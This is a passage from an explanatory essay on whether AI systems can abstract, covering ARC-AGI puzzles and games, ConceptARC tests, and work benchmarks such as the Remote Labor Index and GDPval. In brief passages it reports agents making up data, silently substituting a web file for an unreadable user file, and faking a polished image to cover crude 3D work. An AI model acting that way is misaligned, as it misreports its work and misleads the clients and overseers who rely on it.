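A test with riddles points to a different weakness in larger models. In *The Riddle Riddle* (2026), GPT-5.4 answered 91.1% of riddles correctly in one condition but only 43.5% in another, where the questions contained no trick. It treated about two-thirds of those questions as if they needed an inventive answer. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3.1 did much the same, but Gemini 3.1 Pro mostly avoided the mistake, so this isn't a fixed limit of language models. The models that failed seem to have matched each question to a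 familiar type and missed the difference that mattered. An insurance claims system with this weakness might treat an ordinary claim for a burst pipe as fraud because the letter resembled a known scam.

All these tests give the solver the problem and any example it depends on. They therefore skip retrieval, the step at which most people failed in the tumour experiments. Holyoak (2025), in *Have humans lost their analogical edge?*, rates ChatGPT's analogies as roughly equal to those of college students. But he adds that a person has to pose the problem, and that no AI had yet noticed unprompted that a known case sheds light on a new one in a way that advances knowledge. This concession carries some weight because he had defended the models' abilities against their critics. Higher scores on these tests would not show that AI systems can pose such problems or notice such connections unprompted.

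### From grids to games

ARC puzzles also show the examples and the problem together, but the solver has to find a different rule each time. Models have nearly perfect scores on ARC-AGI-1, so ARC Prize has made harder versions. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the coloured grids but combined several rules or steps in one puzzle. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize's technical report on the next version, gives average human solving times of about 30 seconds for an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and 300 seconds for an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle.

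OpenAI's o3, one of the best systems at the time, scored 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2 in May 2025. The winning entry in that year's contest used a small model with extra training on each puzzle and scored 24%. By July 2026, ARC Prize had verified a score of 92.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

Chollet's earlier doubts still hold for language models that answer without extended reasoning. As of March 2026, ARC Prize reported that these models did poorly even on ARC-AGI-1. The gains came from reasoning models. This fits Chollet's view that a network needs some kind of search, but not a claim that deep learning can't supply the search.

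ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and has at most seven kinds of action, such as pressing a key or clicking on a cell. Nobody explains what the actions do or how to win. Early levels introduce the basic mechanics, and later levels combine them. For example, a player might press a key, see a block slide until it hits a wall, and need that rule again in a later level. The games therefore test whether a system can find for itself the kind of examples that ARC's earlier puzzles supplied.

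### Twice as many moves, a quarter of the score

The score depends on how many actions a player needs. ARC Prize had ten members of the public try each game, and took as its baseline roughly the median number of actions among those who completed a level. The score for a level is:

level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

If people need 20 actions and an AI system needs 40, the system scores (20/40)², or 25%. A system that needs ten times as many actions as people scores 1%. ARC Prize squares the ratio to penalise systems that keep trying moves until something works. It also limits the credit for using fewer actions than people, so that one lucky trick can't make up for failures elsewhere. Only moves in the game count as actions, so the time a system spends thinking between moves doesn't affect its score.

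Later levels count for more. In a game of five levels, they have weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Suppose a system matches people on the first three levels, takes twice as many actions on the fourth and never finishes the fifth:

game score = (1 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 1 + 4 × 0.25 + 5 × 0) / 15 = 7/15, or about 47%

The best model at the launch in March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. ARC Prize stops a system after five times as many actions as a human takes, so any level it finishes earns at least about 4%. The model must therefore have failed to finish at least seven-eighths of the levels, counted by weight, rather than just finishing them slowly.

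By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's testing on its standard set-up. A system could get that score by finishing every level with about 26% more actions than people, or by matching people on some levels and failing the others completely. These two systems would be very different for an employer. Extra actions hardly matter when software fills in a form, but they matter a great deal when each attempt uses up a customer's patience or a laboratory's samples.

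ARC Prize describes the games as 100% solvable by humans, but it kept a game if at least two of the ten people who tried it finished every level. Many games had six or more finishers, so up to four in ten people may have failed one of those. A machine that equals the baseline has therefore matched the people who succeeded, which is harder than matching the average person. That standard is reasonable for replacing a whole workforce, where somebody usually succeeds, but severe for replacing a single worker.

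### The software around the model

A harness is the software that connects a model to a task and determines what the model sees, which tools it can use and how much it remembers. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and, on the same day, 99.9% with another that used OpenAI's own features for managing the text available to the model. More than a third of the possible points therefore depended on how the software handled the model's memory of the game.

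A harness can also contain much human insight into a particular game. ARC Prize describes one that researchers built using only three of the public games. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game, but on a further game the model scored 0.0% with or without it. ARC Prize therefore keeps specially built harnesses off its official list. It wants to measure how systems perform when they are new to the games, and it tells every model only that it is playing a game and should try to win.

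Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Schema*, took a more general approach by having the model write down its theory of the game as a program:

1. The model writes code that predicts what each action will do.
2. The harness replays every move so far through the code and reports any wrong predictions, so that the model can correct its theory.
3. The model searches inside the program for a sequence of moves that should reach its goal, which costs no moves in the real game.
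4. The harness carries out the plan one move at a time and stops at the first result the program didn't predict.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 58.7% on the 25 public games with Anthropic's ordinary coding harness and 99.2% with Schema. With Schema, it finished all 25 games and needed 57% as many actions as people. Zeng and colleagues also tested a weaker model on the ten hardest games. It scored 72.9% with the full harness, 58.8% when notes in ordinary prose replaced the program, and 52.4% when it didn't have to stop the first time the game contradicted its theory. In one run without that stop, the model assumed that it could use a refuelling station twice. It continued for 42 moves after the game had contradicted its theory, then ran out of energy at the empty station.

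These results come from the public games, which are easier than the private ones, and ARC Prize rejects scores on them as a measure of progress. They are still relevant to whether the model or the people who built Schema did the abstracting. Schema's builders supplied a method for forming and testing rules, but the model had to supply the rules. This is close to the combination of networks and program search that Chollet had recommended to Patel. An employer would buy the model and the harness together and has no reason to care which one produced the result, but the distinction matters more to someone who wants to know whether deep learning *alone* can do the job.

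### Did they have the right rule?

A correct grid shows that a system found some rule that works on that grid. Mitchell (2026), in *On Evaluating Abstraction and Analogy in Humans and Machines*, argues that evaluators should also check how the system succeeded and whether it still succeeds when the task changes slightly. Her group's ConceptARC, released in 2023, allows such checks because it organizes ARC-like puzzles around 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". In 2025 the group studied how reasoning models described their rules for these puzzles in words. According to Beger, Yi and Mitchell's summary in *PotARCin* (2026), the models sometimes relied on shortcuts that the puzzles' designers hadn't intended, and sometimes identified a plausible rule but failed to carry it out. Counting correct grids can therefore overstate or understate a model's ability to abstract.

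Another check is whether a model can apply the same rule to many different grids. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that generates new puzzles for each of the 16 concepts. They reviewed 1,600 of these puzzles by hand and gave each puzzle three demonstrations and ten test grids. The best model they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the grids right. It solved at least one grid in 93.2% of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23.2%.

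If the model had had an independent 63.5% chance of getting each grid right, it would have got all ten right for about 1% of the puzzles. So it seems to have applied the rule reliably in a fair number of puzzles and less reliably in many more. It did best when the rule concerned the centre of the grid (83%) and badly when it had to count (33%) or decide whether things were the same or different (36%). Mondorf and colleagues tested only open-weight models, which were weaker than the leading commercial ones. They didn't give the puzzles to people, so we don't know how often someone who had understood such a rule would still get one grid in ten wrong.

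PotARCin asks for five other uses of a rule. Take the small puzzle in which one coloured cell spreads over the whole grid. Someone who has understood it should be able to write a program that does this to any grid, sort correct examples from faulty ones, make up a new example, repair a spoiled one, and work backwards from a finished grid to a possible starting grid. Beger and colleagues gave these five checks to five models, using the 400 public training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and a set of 50 new puzzles that they had designed themselves:

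| Model | Public puzzles: grid correct | Public: all five checks | New puzzles: grid correct | New: all five checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2% | 46.6% | 31.0% | 6.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1% | 58.2% | 45.0% | 4.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6% | 37.6% | 64.0% | 8.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4% | 38.6% | 17.0% | 2.0% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 72.9% | 20.6% | 24.0% | 1.0% |

Much of the drop from 84.2% to 46.6% comes from requiring GPT-5.4 to pass all five checks on the same puzzle. It passed each check between 74% and 85% of the time. If its failures had been unrelated to each other, it would have passed all five on 34% of the puzzles, so 46.6% is better than the separate results suggest. A fair comparison with people would require them to attempt the same five checks, and Beger and colleagues had no such data. The ordering of the models is more informative than the size of the drop. Kimi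 produced the fewest correct grids on the public puzzles but passed all five checks nearly twice as often as MiniMax. Someone choosing between the two by their ordinary ARC scores would have picked MiniMax, which had the poorer grasp of the rules.

Beger and colleagues also compared each model's answers with its own programs. In 639 cases, GPT-5.4 wrote a program that worked on the puzzle's own examples. In 77 of these, about one in eight, it also made up an example that was wrong and contradicted its program. Beger and colleagues take such contradictions as a sign that the models can state a rule correctly without being able to use it. But each check took place in a fresh conversation, so the model had to work out the rule again every time and may have settled on a different one. A person who had written the program a minute earlier would presumably remember it. An employer could often avoid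 the problem by having the model run its program whenever it needed the rule.

Mistakes made by people were the hardest for the models to catch. On the new puzzles, GPT-5.4 accepted 47% of the wrong answers that came from people, but only 3% of those the researchers made by swapping in the output of a different example. People's errors often come from a rule that is nearly right, so spotting them requires knowing the correct rule exactly. A machine that reviewed clerks' decisions would meet mistakes of this kind. The models might do better with more time to think, since Beger and colleagues mostly used low settings to save money. Claude passed all five checks on 37.6% of the public puzzles with time to think and 21.8% without it.

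### Practice on similar puzzles

The gap between scores on public and new puzzles suggests that the models may have been trained on similar puzzles. A developer can have a model invent and solve puzzles in ARC's style, check the solutions with a program and train the model on the reasoning that worked, then repeat this millions of times. ARC Prize believes that something like this has happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether or not anyone intended it. It cites a case in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to colour 3 as green and colour 6 as magenta in its reasoning. ARC uses the same colours, but ARC Prize's instructions to the model mentioned neither ARC nor any colours.

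That passage is good evidence that the model knew ARC. But ARC's puzzles have been public since 2019, and a model trained on the web would almost certainly have seen them, so the passage is only weak evidence that the model practiced on millions of similar ones.

ARC Prize bases its verified scores on unpublished puzzles, so memorised answers can't explain the score of 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2, but practice on similar puzzles might. If the secret puzzles are of the same general kind as the public ones, a model that has worked through enough similar puzzles will have met something close to each secret one. Its success would then be what Chollet calls local generalisation.

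The puzzles that Beger and colleagues designed were new in a stronger sense, and every model did worse on them. GPT-5.4's score fell by 53 percentage points and Claude's by 24. One would expect this if practice explained much of the models' success on ARC-AGI-1. However, the designers estimate that their puzzles are also harder than ARC-AGI-1's, and they checked only that at least one colleague could solve each one. Without solving rates for people on both sets, we can't separate the effect of novelty from that of difficulty.

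ARC-AGI-3 provides a better test, because ARC Prize designed its private games to differ from the public ones. The rise from 0.50% to 62.7% in about six months is hard to attribute to practice on the public games alone. Zeng and colleagues add that models whose training data ended before the games came out score up to about 30% without extra tools. Those models can't have learned from the published games, so part of the improvement must have come from abilities they acquired elsewhere. Practice on similar games may account for some of the remaining rise. ARC Prize tries to exclude systems that developers prepared specially for the test, but it can't inspect how a company trained its model.

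ARC Prize also contrasts models with people, whose reasoning, it says, doesn't depend on knowing the subject. But Webb and colleagues report that how well people use analogies varies dramatically with their expertise in the field, which agrees with the evidence on chess masters and fire commanders. If people reason best where they have practised, a machine's success shouldn't be dismissed just because it came from practice. It is better to compare the amount of practice, and people solve ARC's puzzles after seeing a few examples.

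Mondorf and colleagues measured how much extra examples help. They trained a network with 18 million weights from scratch on their 1,600 puzzles. With three examples of each rule, it got all ten test grids right for 2% of the puzzles. With 24 examples, that rose to 58.3%. Qwen3.5-27B, which has about 1,500 times as many weights, scored far lower, but it saw only three examples.

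## Does success on such tests go with success at real work?

Few jobs involve solving grid puzzles, so to test directly whether automating work requires abstraction, we have to compare how well systems abstract with how much work they can do. If a system that was weak at abstraction took over whole jobs, abstraction would not be necessary for those jobs. If a system kept failing at jobs despite being strong at abstraction, then abstraction would not be enough for them, though it might still be necessary.

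Machines that cannot abstract have already taken over at least one occupation. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, give the example of people who did arithmetic for a living until electronic calculators replaced them. These people retrained for work that no machine could do. The example doesn't refute the necessity claim, because full automation includes the jobs people move into next. A fair test therefore needs many kinds of work, preferably work that wasn't designed to test AI.

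### Two hundred and forty commissions

Mazeika and colleagues built such a test, the Remote Labor Index (RLI), mostly from work that freelancers had already sold. In each of its 240 projects, an AI agent (a model that can use software and act over many steps) receives the client's brief and files and has to produce the finished work. The Center for AI Safety, a US organisation, developed the index with the data company Scale AI. The Center's update, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, includes some of the projects. In one, the client supplies a recorded voice-over and wants a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company. In another, the client wants an engagement ring redrawn with a different cut of stone.

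Three people then compare the agent's work with the professional's and vote on whether it meets the brief at least as well, so that a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. The professionals spent an average of 28.9 hours on a project, though half the projects took 11.5 hours or less. The median price was $200.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects, or six of them. These were cheaper than average. Manus would have earned $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, which is only 1.2%. The record has risen steeply since then, and Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), a Dutch news report, gives the ranking for 10 November 2026:

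| Date | Best agent | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

Second place in November went to Claude Opus 5.5 with 21.3%, just ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 20.8%.

Some of the early rise may come from better testing conditions. According to Brand and Burnham's (2026) review for the research organisation Epoch AI, *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, the first agents had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. By July, agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised drafts. But better conditions are unlikely to explain all of the later gains. In the improved set-up, Fable 5 did about twice as well as Opus 4.8, although it also had three times the budget. Fable 5.2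 then did more than twice as well as Fable 5.1, which scored 17.9%.

The 41.3% rate applies to the projects tested, not to remote work as a whole. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that require talking to the client, working in a team or waiting months to see whether the work succeeded. The index doesn't test tasks such as a claims clerk phoning a policyholder for a missing receipt. It also covers only 23 of Upwork's 64 categories.

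### A day's work with everything supplied

OpenAI's GDPval consists of smaller pieces of work from a wider range of jobs. OpenAI picked 44 occupations with a lot of digital work from the nine industries that contribute most to US economic output, and had experts write 30 tasks for each occupation. The average task takes a professional about seven hours. In one task, the supervisor of a private investigation firm has to combine two field investigators' reports and some images into a single report on an insurance claim.

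Human experts grade GDPval by comparing the AI's work with a professional's and choosing the one they prefer or calling a tie. Windfall Trust's *OpenAI and the Center for AI Safety disagree* reports that graders preferred the best model in OpenAI's original study, Claude Opus 4.1, in 47% of cases. By February 2026, according to Brand and Burnham, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74%, with 60% wins and 14% ties.

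More recent scores come from GDPval-AA, a version run by the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026). In June, Fable 5 received an Elo rating of 1932, well ahead of the previous leader. In this version, a language model does the grading and compares AI systems only with each other, so the rating doesn't measure how often Fable 5 would beat a professional.

GPT-5.2 at its highest effort setting matched or beat professionals on 71% of GDPval tasks. At medium effort, it completed 2.5% of the RLI projects. The difference in effort is very unlikely to explain a gap this large. GDPval tasks are mostly research and writing, while the RLI is heavily weighted towards design, video and 3D models. Any comparison of abstraction with real work therefore depends on which work is chosen.

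### Helping and replacing

Brand and Burnham argue that even a perfect score on these tests wouldn't mean machines could replace whole professions. Each task comes with one fixed set of instructions. The worker can't ask what the client really wants, and doesn't have to consider a company's policies or its other projects. Brand and Burnham expect people to spend less time doing tasks and more time delegating them and checking the results, as programmers already do.

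For the client, though, there is sometimes no difference between helping and replacing. A shop owner who would have paid a freelancer for a logo but gets an acceptable one from an agent has replaced the freelancer for that commission. The occupation survives as long as enough other commissions still need a person.

Wang and colleagues recorded 48 people and four AI agents doing 16 computer tasks, such as checking attendance data or designing a company web page, and broke the recordings into steps they could compare. People who fitted AI tools into their usual way of working were 24.3% faster, while those who handed the work over to AI were 17.7% slower, largely because they had to check and correct the AI's output. Only a quarter of the human activities involved AI, so these percentages are based on few cases.

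The agents finished at least 88% faster than people and cost at least 90% less, but their work was worse. They sometimes made up data to produce a plausible result. When an agent couldn't read a user's file, it might fetch a different one from the web and carry on. The agents were based on models from 2025 or earlier, so their error rates are out of date, but an employer still has to account for the cost of catching such errors.

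Suppose that an insurance report takes $100 of a clerk's time. An agent can attempt it for $5, checking the attempt costs $20, and the clerk redoes any report that fails. If a share p of the attempts succeed, the average cost is:

cost = 5 + 20 + (1 − p) × 100

The insurer saves money only if p is above 25%. The report would cost $109 at 15.8%, the July record on the RLI, and $84 at 41.3%, the November record. So an agent that fails most of the time can already be worth using, but the insurer still needs clerks who can do the whole job.

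Full automation also requires a machine to check the work. The Center for AI Safety tried this by building an AI judge and adjusting it until its overall pass rate on earlier models matched the human judges'. On projects by GPT-5.5, a newer model, the AI judge passed 17.9% and the human judges passed 6.25%. Even if the AI judge had passed everything the human judges did, they would have rejected about 65% of the work it accepted. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom. A judge would have had to open the project's 3D model to see that it was crude and misshapen.

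In a survey of platform workers for PYMNTS's *The Wage to Wallet™ Index*, 36.6% of digital freelancers said that clients had asked them to fix or finish work made by AI, and 28.7% had been asked to charge less because AI could do the work more cheaply. Yet 45% had more work than a year earlier and only 15% had less. *Work at the Frontier*, a joint study by OpenAI and Upwork, finds larger budgets and more hours for AI-related projects. OpenAI has an obvious interest in that finding, but the survey also indicates that demand is changing more than it is disappearing.

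### Puzzle scores and work scores

Two models have both an RLI score and an ARC-AGI-3 score from ARC Prize's own testing:

| Model | ARC-AGI-3, standard set-up | RLI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | 4.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 20.8% |

Astra was better than Opus 4.6 at finding the rules of unfamiliar games and also did more work, as a supporter of the necessity claim would expect. But Astra is also newer and better at many other things. With OpenAI's own memory features, it scored nearly perfectly on the games, yet it failed about four in five of the RLI projects. If the games measure abstraction, Astra is close to being a system that is strong at abstraction but still fails at work.

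Opus 4.6 is a less convincing example of the opposite case. It made almost no progress in the games but completed ten commissions. However, it solved most of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles in Beger and colleagues' tests, so it had some ability to abstract. Completing ten commissions is also far less than doing a whole occupation.

More pairs of scores would give a correlation, but a correlation couldn't show that abstraction makes a model good at work. Epoch AI has found that models' scores on very different tests largely rise and fall together, as if one general ability lay behind most of them. (A smaller, second pattern separates models that are good at acting over many steps from those that are better at vision and mathematics.) Almost any two tests will therefore correlate, even if neither uses the ability that the other measures.

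Let A be a model's score on an abstraction test, W its score at work and G its general ability. If A and W are related only because both depend on G, their correlation will be:

r(A, W) = r(A, G) × r(W, G)

With invented correlations of 0.9 between abstraction and general ability and 0.8 between work and general ability, the product is 0.72. Someone who plotted the scores would see a strong relationship between puzzles and work even though skill at the puzzles contributed nothing of its own. To look for a separate contribution, one can remove the part that general ability explains:

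r(A, W with G removed) = [ r(A, W) − r(A, G) × r(W, G) ] / √[ (1 − r(A, G)²) × (1 − r(W, G)²) ]

If the observed correlation between abstraction and work were 0.80, the partial correlation controlling for general ability would be 0.08 / 0.26, or about 0.31, which is much weaker but still positive. However, general ability may consist partly of abstraction, in which case controlling for it also removes some of the effect being measured.

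An experiment would be more informative. A developer could train one copy of a model on puzzles like ARC's and another copy, for the same length of time, on something unrelated, then give both the same commissions. Or judges could rate each commission beforehand by how much it depends on finding an unfamiliar rule. If abstraction is the obstacle, agents should fail mainly on the commissions with high ratings, even when the others are just as long and just as visual.

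Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) offer an indirect clue in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*. They collected more than 60,000 ratings by experienced workers of AI's performance on over 6,000 text tasks, and found that AI mainly improves gradually on most tasks at once rather than in sudden jumps on narrow sets of tasks. If models lacked a single ability and then acquired it, one might expect a jump on the tasks that need it. A gradual rise fits general improvement better, but it would also fit an ability to abstract that developed gradually and helped a little with most tasks.

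General ability isn't sufficient for work either. Epoch's staff have begun testing AI on tasks they regularly do themselves, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the top-scoring models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average against the standards Epoch applies to its own staff. In a later test of six models, including the two that lead Epoch's overall index of AI capabilities, none met the standard for an employee (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

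A score of 65% on a marking scheme doesn't mean that 65% of the tasks were good enough to use, since one serious error can make a report unusable even if it meets every other requirement. Hong and colleagues give several reasons why models can do better on benchmarks than at work. Benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to mark, and their makers often set the difficulty by what earlier AI could do, without reference to people. Developers also sometimes train models for a particular test.

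### What goes wrong

Mazeika and colleagues sorted the judges' written reasons for rejecting work in about 400 evaluations. One piece of work could have several faults:

| Fault | Share of agents' work affected |
|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% |
| Incomplete | 35.7% |
| Corrupted or unusable files | 17.6% |
| Inconsistencies between files | 14.8% |

One video lasted eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes. In other projects, a house looked different from one view to the next, or a floor plan didn't match the client's sketch.

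These categories describe faults in the work, and the same fault can have different causes. An agent might deliver eight seconds of video because its tool couldn't make a longer clip, because it ran out of time, or because it lost track of the request. None of those causes looks like an inability to find an abstract rule. The mismatched floor plan is a more plausible example of that inability, because the agent has to carry relations between rooms from one drawing to another. But the agent may instead have failed to see the sketch properly.

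There is good evidence that weak perception explains some of the agents' failures. Mazeika and colleagues attribute many failures to agents' inability to check and correct their own work, especially when checking requires looking at a building from several sides or playing a game. Agents did better at writing reports, retrieving data, making logos and editing sound. Wang and colleagues observed agents writing programs for nearly every task, even visual design, which people did by working directly on the screen. An agent that places a logo by calculating its coordinates may not notice that the logo covers someone's face.

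Another common explanation is that small errors add up over a long task. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and can't recover from an error, it will complete 100 steps 37% of the time and 300 steps only 5% of the time. So longer tasks should be much harder. In coding they are, according to the Center for AI Safety, but on the RLI the success rate was, if anything, slightly higher for tasks that took professionals longer.

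How long a task takes a person may be a poor guide to how many steps an agent needs. A model can make digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but current agents can't transcribe a piece of music, which a skilled musician can do quickly. This weakens the test of the error theory, and it also means employers can't find safe tasks for an agent just by picking short ones.

Task length also doesn't seem to explain the leading scores of February 2026. The best models got 30% on APEX-Agents, whose tasks take a professional about two hours; 74% on GDPval, whose tasks take seven hours; and 4% on the RLI, whose tasks take 29 hours. APEX-Agents includes unfinished projects and files about other clients alongside its tasks, while GDPval supplies only what the worker needs. Brand and Burnham think this extra material makes APEX-Agents more realistic. It could also explain why scores were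 lower on APEX-Agents than on GDPval despite the shorter tasks, though the APEX-Agents tasks had also been revised specifically to make them harder for AI models.

Finding the right information is a large part of many jobs, and some of that information isn't written down. A new claims clerk has to learn which repair firm inflates its estimates and which manager wants to hear about problems early. But missing information can't explain most of the failures on the RLI, because Mazeika and colleagues checked that each brief and its files contained enough information to do the project.

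In a 2025 essay, *Why I Don't Think AGI Is Right Around the Corner*, Patel argued that models do better on tests than in jobs because they can't learn on the job. He thinks people are useful at work mainly because they build up context, examine their failures and make small improvements as they practise. A language model may do a task better than the average person on the first day, but its user can't coach it the way a manager coaches an employee.

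He compared the usual remedy, writing better instructions, to a strange way of teaching the saxophone. A student tries once and makes a mistake. The teacher sends her away, writes down what went wrong and gives the notes to the next student, who has never touched a saxophone. Nobody learns to play this way, however good the notes become. A model can improve within one session, but it loses much of what it has picked up when the session ends.

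A failure to learn from week to week may explain why models fall short in jobs, but it can't explain why they fail on the RLI, where an agent does each project once and gets no comments from the client. Epoch's tests don't show whether it is the cause in jobs, because a model could miss the standard for an employee by doing each task badly.

Patel's complaint also overlaps with Chollet's. Suppose a manager corrects a clerk on two drone claims. To apply the corrections to a third claim, she has to work out what they have in common, which takes abstraction, and then remember it. A model could be good at abstraction and still need the same two corrections every day because it remembers nothing from the day before. Better storage would help that model a great deal, but it would do little for one that kept every correction and never worked out what they had in common.

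Developers have started to measure this kind of learning. ByteDance's EdgeBench uses tasks on which older and newer agents do about equally well at first, then measures how fast each improves. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* (2026), learning speed has been doubling every three months. If that is right, Patel's obstacle is shrinking. However, improving at a test over repeated attempts is easier than learning an office's habits over a year.

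### Research as the hardest case

A lack of abstraction should do the most damage in research, because nobody has a procedure for answering an open question.

*Can AI Agents Conduct Open-Ended AI Research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested agents running Claude Opus 4.8 on two questions from AI research that had not yet been published, so the agents couldn't have read the answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had done the original work rejected both of the resulting papers. Two cases can't give a failure rate, and those researchers had their own ideas about how to answer the questions. Still, the result separates getting experiments to run from producing research that experts accept, two parts of the work that coding tests combine.

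OpenAI's evidence comes from inside the company. In September 2026 it said that its systems had reached the level of a research "intern", meaning that they can do, under human direction, well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Yet people had to step in during more than half of the *successful* agent tasks lasting four to eight hours. The agents' help is still useful, but a success rate that counts such tasks overstates how much they can do on their own. It also doesn't show whether a person supplied a missing file or the central idea.

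The evidence from mathematics looks more favourable to AI. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by a model it had not released. Many include proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, though people must still check that the formal statement matches what the mathematicians meant. OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors, so the 722 manuscripts shouldn't count as 722 established theorems. In physics, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, by thezvi, relays Anthropic's claim that Fable 5.2 solved two open problems, but a company's announcement is weaker evidence than a proof that anyone can check.

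If the formally checked results are as new as OpenAI says, the model can't have copied them from its training data. It must have found them by combining what it knew, which is hard to reconcile with the view that deep networks only retrieve stored templates. The results are weaker evidence of how far the model had to transfer an idea, because Lean would accept a valid proof whether it depended on a surprising analogy with another field or on a long search through familiar techniques.

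Cao and Yang suggest that AI might do better at mathematics than at other research because today's systems work best when people supply the concepts for stating a solution and a quick way to check it. A proof checker gives a result at once, while a drug trial can take years. A harder problem, which they call the verifier gap, arises when someone proposes a new concept whose value nobody can yet judge. Later theories and experiments showed the value of "entropy" and "gene", so no test available when those concepts were proposed could have fully measured it.

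By their standard, a new concept should shorten solutions by more than the length its definition adds, and it should make it possible to solve some problems that previously took too much work to solve. One could apply this standard to OpenAI's manuscripts by looking for definitions that the model invented and that later proofs reuse. An earlier program, DreamCoder, already builds and reuses concepts on a small scale: it solves programming puzzles, saves recurring pieces of code as new building blocks, and uses them to solve harder puzzles. But its designers gave it both the puzzles and the test of success.
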